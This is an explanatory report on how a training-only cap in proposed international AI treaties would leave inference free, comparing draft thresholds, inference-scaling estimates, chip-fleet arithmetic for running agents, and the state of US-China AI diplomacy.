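# Inference and deployment compute under a cap on AI training

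## What a training-only cap would limit and what it would leave free

A compute cap is a proposed legal limit on how much calculation a developer may use to train an AI model. Several research groups have drafted international agreements based on such caps, mostly out of concern that companies or states will otherwise build systems they cannot control. The drafts concentrate on training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, and some put no limit on running the model afterwards. Under those drafts, two countries that may no longer train larger models could still compete by running more copies of the models they have and using them more widely. Whether this would matter, and to which country, depends first on what the cap covers.

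### Training, inference and their units

Compute is the calculation that chips perform. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. They give total compute in FLOP and the rate of computing in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second, and analysts compare mixed stocks of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Because totals run to 24 zeros and more, people usually compare them by orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

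A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until it predicts the next token well. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions or work through long problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Pre-training used to be much the larger of the two stages.

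A training-only cap limits the compute used to make a model but not the compute used to run it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the chips a company or country uses for it are its inference fleet. Each token takes some compute, so the total grows with use. Unlike a training run, which ends, a deployed model occupies chips for as long as people use it.

### Where the proposals draw the line

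Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Four of the proposals deal with verification and leave the numbers open. The other four, all from 2025, name thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. In the table below, anything above a strict limit is illegal, and anything above a regulated level needs a licence or monitoring.

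| Proposal | Strict limit per training run | Regulated level per training run | Strict limit on speed | Regulated level of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
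| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers have already used. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁷ would permit training runs up to 200 times as large as gpt-oss-120B's. The MIRI group chose the lower limit because nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities, and because they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

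The four proposals split differently on inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues cap only the total compute per training run, which on its face leaves inference unrestricted. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also limit computing speed, so neither of their proposals is a clear example of a training-only cap. A speed limit applies to a cluster of chips whatever the chips are calculating, so it could curb inference too unless the treaty exempts inference.

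The MIRI draft is the clearest case, and it deliberately leaves inference free. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors start with continuous physical access to these facilities and first establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves, which would allow more use with fewer inspections. The draft describes no limit on how much inference the monitored chips may perform.

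The freedom to run inference has limits in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten point to an article in the same draft that requires operators to power off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. A country whose chips were hard to inspect could therefore lose inference along with training. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that both the MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues include caps on chip production, which would leave fewer chips for inference.

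### Models that already exist

A limit on training runs doesn't apply to runs that finished before the treaty began, so older models can stay in service unless a proposal separately restricts their use. Scher and colleagues intend this outcome. Their ban covers new training, and they count continued access to current applications among the plan's merits. Under their limit, nobody could legally repeat the run that produced DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the parameters, so anyone with enough chips could keep running it.

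Models from before the treaty might remain the best available for years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year as algorithms improved. At that rate, a developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would need a little over four years to match a model that had taken 10²⁶ before the treaty. The MIRI draft would lengthen the wait, since it also bans research into better algorithms for general AI, and its limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would restrict how far anyone could improve an old model. During those years each country would rely largely on the models it held at the cut-off date, which would favour whichever country was ahead at that point. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reckons that American laboratories are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the Spanish-language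 technology site Diario TI.

The MIRI group argued in November 2025 that a training limit suffices only if the world stops before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, or that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. A year later METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The public cannot fully check the finding because, Diario TI reports, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Amodei himself maintains that models cannot yet build their successors without people. Whether a near-doubling amounts to substantial automation is debatable,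 but it is close enough that a treaty of the kind MIRI proposes, signed now, might not meet the group's own condition for leaving inference free.

### One million chips for a year

Training up to the cap would occupy only a small part of a large fleet. For example, suppose an owner has one million H100s that achieve 40% of their top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Engineers call this share utilisation.

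- Speed of the fleet: 1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Output in a year of 31.5 million seconds: about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- Time for one run of 10²⁵ FLOP: 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.
- Share of the year: about 0.08%.

The seven hours are only a way to express the run's share of the fleet's annual output, since no developer would spread a single run so evenly over a million chips. That share depends little on the assumptions. At 50% utilisation, the figure Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates, the run would take about five and a half hours. The choice of threshold matters more. A run at the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 42 minutes. One at 10²⁷ FLOP would take 29 days, leaving the owner 92% of the fleet's annual output for other purposes.

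Some of that remainder would still go to training. The limits apply to each run, not to the year's total, so the owner could train a hundred separate models at 10²⁵ FLOP each and use only 8% of the compute. Experiments would take a further share. The MIRI draft would restrict these uses by requiring approval for every run above 10²² FLOP, while a treaty with only a strict limit would not. Still, a developer who had planned to use a fleet for months on one giant run would have to find another use for the chips, and H100s can do inference as well as training, so the cap could enlarge inference fleets, at least for a while.

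The same arithmetic makes the limits easy to break in secret. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a facility of that size from its cooling equipment if nobody is hiding it, but that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain why the MIRI group can leave clusters that small unmonitored. Because chips in the inference fleet could be used for training, inspectors have to watch them even under a treaty that doesn't limit inference.

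### Where the politics stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to cap compute of any kind.

American officials arrived at talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls on chips, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

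The United States and China went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next session due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

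Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the account Bessent gave on television the next day was narrower and more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Two days before the meeting, no public statement had settled who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

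Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear at present. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, he reasons that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Meanwhile, the United States restricts China's compute unilaterally. On 16 November, its Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips, a measure that Chinese ministries opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Unlike a training cap, such controls also restrict inference, because a country cannot use chips it cannot reach for either purpose.

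Industry leaders who want a slower pace have mostly proposed measures other than a cap on training compute. In his September essay, Amodei suggested an international speed limit on self-improving AI and likened it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for American legislation, including a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. The principle relevant to caps, as Diario TI summarises it, would let regulators block the training or deployment of any model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. It would do this instead of limiting compute. A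 qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no values.

That scheme extends beyond training to deployment. But it governs whether a model may run at all, and once a model has passed, the principle as summarised doesn't limit how many copies its owner runs. Many models also perform better when they spend more compute on each task, so the agency would have to decide how much inference to allow during the test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a proposal within hours of Amodei's. It would also restrict ability, through flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

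### The argument in four premises

The case that a training-only cap would leave one country with a real advantage has four premises.

1. The cap leaves inference free.
2. More inference on a capped model buys something of value, whether better answers or a greater quantity of work.
3. Wide use turns that value into national strength. This depends on adoption, which is whether people, firms and agencies use AI at all, and on diffusion, which also includes how intensively they use it and how far they reorganise their work around it.
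4. The United States and China are unequal, either in how much inference they can run or in how widely and how well they use AI.

The argument fails if any of the four premises is false. If the second is weak, for instance, a country with ten times the chips would gain little from them once training stopped. The "or" in the fourth premise also allows for one country to lead in capacity and the other in use. In that case, the four premises would show that an advantage exists but not which country has it.

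## Spending more compute per answer to make up for less training

Using more compute on each task can produce better answers from a model without changing its parameters. Researchers call this inference scaling. If it worked well enough, a developer limited to a small training run could use inference to recover the capability lost to the cap, and whoever had the most chips could recover the most.

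### How a fixed model gets better answers

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on an earlier step or detect a mistake and start again. Researchers measure the extra reasoning by the number of tokens generated or lines of reasoning explored, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

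Early language models gained little from longer reasoning. That began to change with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit reinforcement learning. This extra training can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so even the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training might allow it.

Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the standard measure, pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

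pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, a hundred attempts give it only a 1% chance. The owner also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A computer can test a program automatically, but a person or another model has to judge business plans and may pick a bad one.

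Agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, combine the two methods. A coding agent, for instance, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and each round takes more inference. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, that one such task can take hundreds of calls to the model.

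### Ord's challenge to training limits

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in February 2025 that inference scaling could defeat limits on training compute. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each extra order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly as if it had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

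Those two figures are the lowest and highest strict limits in the draft treaties. If Ord's example held for most tasks, a country under MIRI's limit could use more inference compute to match the performance that the loosest proposals would let it reach through training.

Ord acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that many techniques hit a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing. He doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times the compute. But he thought the laboratories were raising the plateaus quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) softened his claim, writing that inference scaling "complicates" training thresholds where he had earlier described it as "breaking" them. He added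 that the most capable models would probably still be heavily trained ones, since those gain from extra inference too.

Caparelli Piochi puts the case more strongly and cites DeepSeek-R1 as proof. The model was trained with well under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act applies its stricter rules, yet it matched the reported performance of o1. But o1 also reasons at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much inference contributed.

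In a better example from Goemans and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, which they consider the better model in general, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite a Qwen model with four billion parameters that performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, by using a new technique for scaling inference. But both are cases where the substitution worked, so they don't show how much inference it usually takes to replace a given amount of training.

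### How much inference replaces how much training

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much extra compute per answer can make up for less training. They examined five techniques, including repeated sampling, step-by-step reasoning and the search through possible moves that game-playing programs use, and concluded that the amount depends on the task. Most later writers, including Ord, use their estimate.

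| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or break into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

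Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from whether candidate answers can be checked. Villalobos and Atkinson looked at AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. They estimated that when a test could check every candidate, a million times more inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, its success rate levelled off, and more inference could replace at most a tenfold increase in training, which required about 28 times the inference.

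They had low confidence in the larger figure because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and because the gains eventually fell to zero on an easier set of mathematics problems. Techniques can also interfere with one another, so they expected combining them to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, unless answers were easy to check.

Ord's 0.7 is well within the range in the top row, but he applies it across four orders of magnitude of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson expect the trade-off to stop working after one or two orders of magnitude for most language tasks, and Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also limits it to a span that is often a few orders of magnitude. The increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ is therefore plausible for proving theorems or for code with good tests, but much less plausible for everything else.

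### Testing the estimate on recent models

The 2023 estimate predates reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked it against these newer models. He did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, whose own thresholds the results could support or undermine. He collected scores and token counts published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four benchmarks, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this with the models grouped by training compute.

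In every half-year of releases examined, scores rose as models used more tokens and then flattened. Newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores flattened, but the gain per token showed no steady trend. At any given number of tokens, models with more training scored higher.

Some of the flattening may come from the tests, because a model that already answers nearly every question has little left to gain. The curves also connect results from different models, so they don't directly show what happens as a single model's budget keeps rising.

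Ruiloba Portilla plotted training compute on the horizontal axis and tokens on the vertical axis, and combinations with the same score formed a rough L, as Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted. Near the corner of the L, a developer can make up for some lost training by using more tokens. This no longer works on the vertical part, where adding tokens doesn't make up for any further loss of training. On the horizontal part, more training no longer reduces the number of tokens needed.

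His worked example comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, apparently for the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own figures give less:

- Ratio of tokens: 1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4.
- In orders of magnitude: log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16.

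A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude, but it means that substituting inference for training takes less compute than he reports.

Even a factor of 14 probably overstates the extra compute needed, because it measures tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. A model performs roughly two floating-point operations per token for every parameter it uses. Under the standard rule for sizing models, which Roberts and colleagues restate, the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then have about a third of the parameters, so generating 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute.

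Real models don't always follow that rule. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ about ninefold in training compute, but each uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. At that ratio, a smaller model generating 14.4 times as many tokens would use about ten times the compute. These figures are illustrations, because the models in Ruiloba Portilla's two groups vary in size, but they suggest that models with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly five to ten times as much inference compute on this test.

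The gpt-oss pair is also the study's cleanest comparison, because OpenAI released both models on the same day and each can run at different levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools.

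Ruiloba Portilla thinks the smaller model gains most from additional tokens on problems already within its reach, while the larger model gains more on harder ones. Each of his lines is based on only two effort settings, low and high, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the pattern is real, a model under a training cap starts lower on hard tasks and also gains less from each additional token.

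He concludes that training thresholds remain useful. That seems right for a single run of a model on questions of this kind. But his data don't cover repeated sampling and filtering, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found by far the largest tradeoff between training and inference compute.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Repeated attempts should work best in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used such checks to test models on unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or promoted, all open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, working as an agent with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

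A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. All five nominally had the same allowance, so the difference came from the model.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and the number of conjectures it had solved rose to five. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and another in all four. It solved the three new ones less reliably. Two were each solved in one attempt out of three, for $363 and $617, and the third in two out of four, for $405 and $1,384. So without further training, the model could solve problems at a higher budget that it had failed to solve at a lower one.

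The extra solutions were expensive, however. Adamczewski and Bloom put the total at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, which is what 68 attempts at $300 each would cost. But Astra's prices were about twice what Epoch AI had assumed, so each failed attempt in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572. At those prices, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three conjectures, one of which Adamczewski and Bloom excluded from the score because it cost $405. If the $220,000 is also at actual prices, spending about six times as much produced five solutions instead of three. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after a total of 172 completed attempts.

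This was not a controlled test of inference scaling. The agent's set-up varied, some conjectures got more attempts than others, and the authors measured spending in dollars rather than compute in FLOP. They say that a systematic study has yet to be done.

The failures also don't prove that the other conjectures are beyond AI. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions were produced outside Epoch AI's protocol, so they don't show whether a better model or a bigger budget made the difference.

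### Which tasks reward extra inference

Ord expects the largest gains on problems with verifiable answers, and on tasks that take people a long time and require methodical reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson expect little gain on tasks that depend on specific facts, because thinking longer doesn't supply a fact the model never learned. They also doubt that many economically important tasks would be easy to check, though they name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Hacking and chip design would both matter a good deal in a rivalry between states.

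*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that in a simplified setting, extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the judge that picks the best answer is good. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. But a task can be long and laborious for a person while still being within a model's reach, so this result does not necessarily contradict Ord, though it seems to at first. Proving a theorem, for example, can take a mathematician months, and Astra did it reliably for two of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to later work by Ord, agrees with him that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can solve at all. When the model's chance of success is close to zero, even a huge number of attempts may be wasted, as the formula for pass@k implies.

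Making answers easy to check can take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems, the proof ran to 18 pages, but a version that Lean could check took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some work also allows only one attempt. An army can simulate a battle many times, but it can't repeat the real one and keep the best result.

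Developers could also design future models to suit repeated sampling. Roberts and colleagues found that if a developer knows it will sample a model many times, it should use the same training compute to train a much smaller model on far more text. Each attempt is then weaker but takes less compute, so the model's owner can run more of them. A cap on total training compute wouldn't prevent this. Their experiments used models of under a billion parameters on simple tasks, though, so the result may not hold for models near the proposed limits.

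### How far a larger fleet could lift a capped model

If two countries run the same capped model and one has ten times the chips, that country can give every task ten times the inference compute. Its model would then perform as if it had been trained with about five times the compute by Ord's rule, or three to ten times by Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for most language tasks. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI group cites, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of progress. That gain is a real lead, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold gap between the draft treaties' strictest and loosest limits.

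A fleet a hundred times larger would gain about 25-fold by the same rule, but many tasks would be at or near their plateau by then. Reasoning models may already have captured part of the available gain, because they use far more compute per answer than the models of 2023 did. Better techniques could raise the plateau again.

Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A country with a larger fleet that used its whole advantage to improve its answers would produce no more of them than its rival. Adding chips also can't always speed up a single line of reasoning, since the model produces tokens one after another, and one of Astra's proofs took 41 hours.

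The country with fewer chips can concentrate them too. All of Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which either government could easily afford. Both countries could push the same model close to its plateau on a handful of vital problems. The country with more chips would get little improvement in the quality of its answers, but it could do this for many more problems at once.

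## How a stock of chips becomes a quantity of AI work

A larger fleet can also run more copies of the same model, each on a different task. The number of copies depends on how much computation each one needs per second and how much the chips can deliver.

### From chips to agents

The two floating-point operations per token for each parameter in use, or active parameter, are a multiplication and an addition. They give a formula:

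agents at work = (chips × top speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

Suppose an owner runs a model with 100 billion active parameters on one million H100s at 10% utilisation, and each agent writes 50 tokens per second.

- Usable speed of the fleet: 1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Compute per token: 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- Output of the fleet: 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second, or 500 per chip.
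- Agents at work: 5 × 10⁸ ÷ 50 = 10 million.

The figure of 500 tokens per second per chip is realistic for short tasks. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a mathematical model to estimate how fast and cheaply H100s can serve five well-known language models. Its results work out to between 130 and 2,100 tokens per second per chip, with DeepSeek-V3 at about 530.

Ten million agents running around the clock would work as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. Epoch AI thinks the current build-out of compute could support more agents than the United States has workers. But an hour of an agent's work isn't yet worth an hour of a person's. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

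The formula also leaves out reading. At each step, an agent's model receives the whole record of the task so far, so agents read nearly 100 times as much as they write, according to *The Harness Effect* (2026). Most of that text takes little compute to process because the operator has cached (stored) the results of the first reading. For a coding agent in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached text made up at least 90% of all tokens, while the tokens the agent wrote made up about 3% of the total and half the cost. If cost is a fair guide to compute, accounting for reading would cut the estimate from ten million agents to about five million.

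Waiting increases the number of agents a stock of chips can serve, because an agent needs no computation while it waits for a program to finish or a person to decide what to do next. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that agents now spend most of their time waiting for someone's next command. Chips that can keep ten million agents generating text continuously could therefore serve many more agents that work intermittently.

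### Why chips run far below their top speed

Training runs reach about 40% utilisation, but 10% is a reasonable guess for a model writing text, mainly because its speed is limited by how fast chips can read from memory. An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but can read only 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, and generating each token requires reading all the model's active parameters again. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model in the example takes up 200 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the operator has to spread the model over at least three chips. If the chips served one agent at a time, they would spend about 300 times as long reading parameters as calculating with them.

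Operators get around this by batching, which means reading the parameters once to produce the next token for many agents. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calculates that for one layer, a batch of 256 cuts the cost of each request by a factor of about 256. By Erdil's formula, reading and arithmetic take equal time on an H100 at a batch of about 300.

Operators stay below full utilisation because customers want quick answers. To answer quickly, they spread a model over more chips, which must combine their results several times in every layer. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but Erdil finds that on short texts these delays slow the model more than memory does. He estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, reaches 17% utilisation when it generates text. He expects 50% or more when it reads text, because it can process many words in parallel.

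Long tasks use more memory because the cached results have to stay on the chips while an agent works, and the model reads them again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the cached results for a text of 100,000 tokens take up 36 GB. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, since every agent has its own text. At 50 tokens per second, an H100 can read only 66 GB per token, which is enough for fewer than two such agents. The million chips would then support under two million agents instead of ten million.

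Engineers have found several ways to make inference more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens to about a sixth of the size, but this adds arithmetic that can become the main cost on texts of 10,000 tokens. According to Erdil, storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen would cut the cost of running Llama 3 70B by two-thirds. Operators can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which he estimates would double the speed of Meta's largest Llama 3 model at about the same cost per token.

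The biggest change comes from mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. Using 5.1 billion in the formula gives nearly 200 million agents, which is an overestimate because utilisation would fall. The chips still have to hold the whole model, and different agents need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single agent needs about 3% of them, but a batch of 100 needs about 96%. The chips then read almost the entire model to do very little arithmetic, so the operator needs a much larger batch to keep them busy. Companies with heavy traffic can fill such batches more easily than small companies can.

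A count in H100-equivalents can misjudge how much inference a country can run, because inference also depends on memory. IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the H20, a chip Nvidia was then selling to China, was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, though not particularly fast at training. IFP proposed that export controls also consider memory bandwidth.

### How fast the same work gets cheaper

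The same chips can do more work each year as models and software become more efficient. Researchers track this mainly through the price of a fixed level of ability, and their estimates of how fast it falls differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT FutureTech group, combines archived prices with the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. The table compares their results with others. A factor of 10 means the price falls to a tenth in a year.

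| Estimate | What it follows | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks | median 73 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running one benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for ability | about 1.7 |

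Some of the disagreement comes from counting tokens instead of tasks. Reasoning models write more tokens per answer, so the price of a token can fall while the price of an answer doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figure is below Epoch AI's from 2025, along with covering a later period and many more models. They also found that the decline depends on the level of ability, with prices on the science questions of GPQA Diamond falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Ruiloba Portilla's median depends heavily on how the data are weighted and which thresholds are included. A different weighting of the same data gives 32,000, which falls to 27 if a threshold distorted by one expensive early reasoning model is left out.

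Zhu's figure is the lowest partly because he tracks all the models on sale, while the others mostly track the cheapest model at each level of ability. He also finds no clear fall between January and July 2026. By his central estimate, the whole decline came in 2025, half of it in two months when better models went on sale at close to the old models' prices.

An August version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's November version drops that claim and concludes only that the data "do not establish" a decline. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he applied to all the earlier months, and they cover 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's 2026 data. So he can't confirm or refute Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of completing tasks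 falls 13-fold a year.

Only part of any fall in price comes from getting more work out of the same chips. When competition cuts a company's profit margin, its fleet produces no more tokens. Cheaper hardware helps only an owner who buys more of it. Better algorithms do let an existing fleet do more, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the factor as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

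A cap could slow even that improvement. Some of it comes from training new, smaller models to do what larger ones did, and a treaty like MIRI's would restrict both the training and the research behind it. Improvements in batching and memory use don't require a new model, so they could continue unless the treaty also banned research into them.

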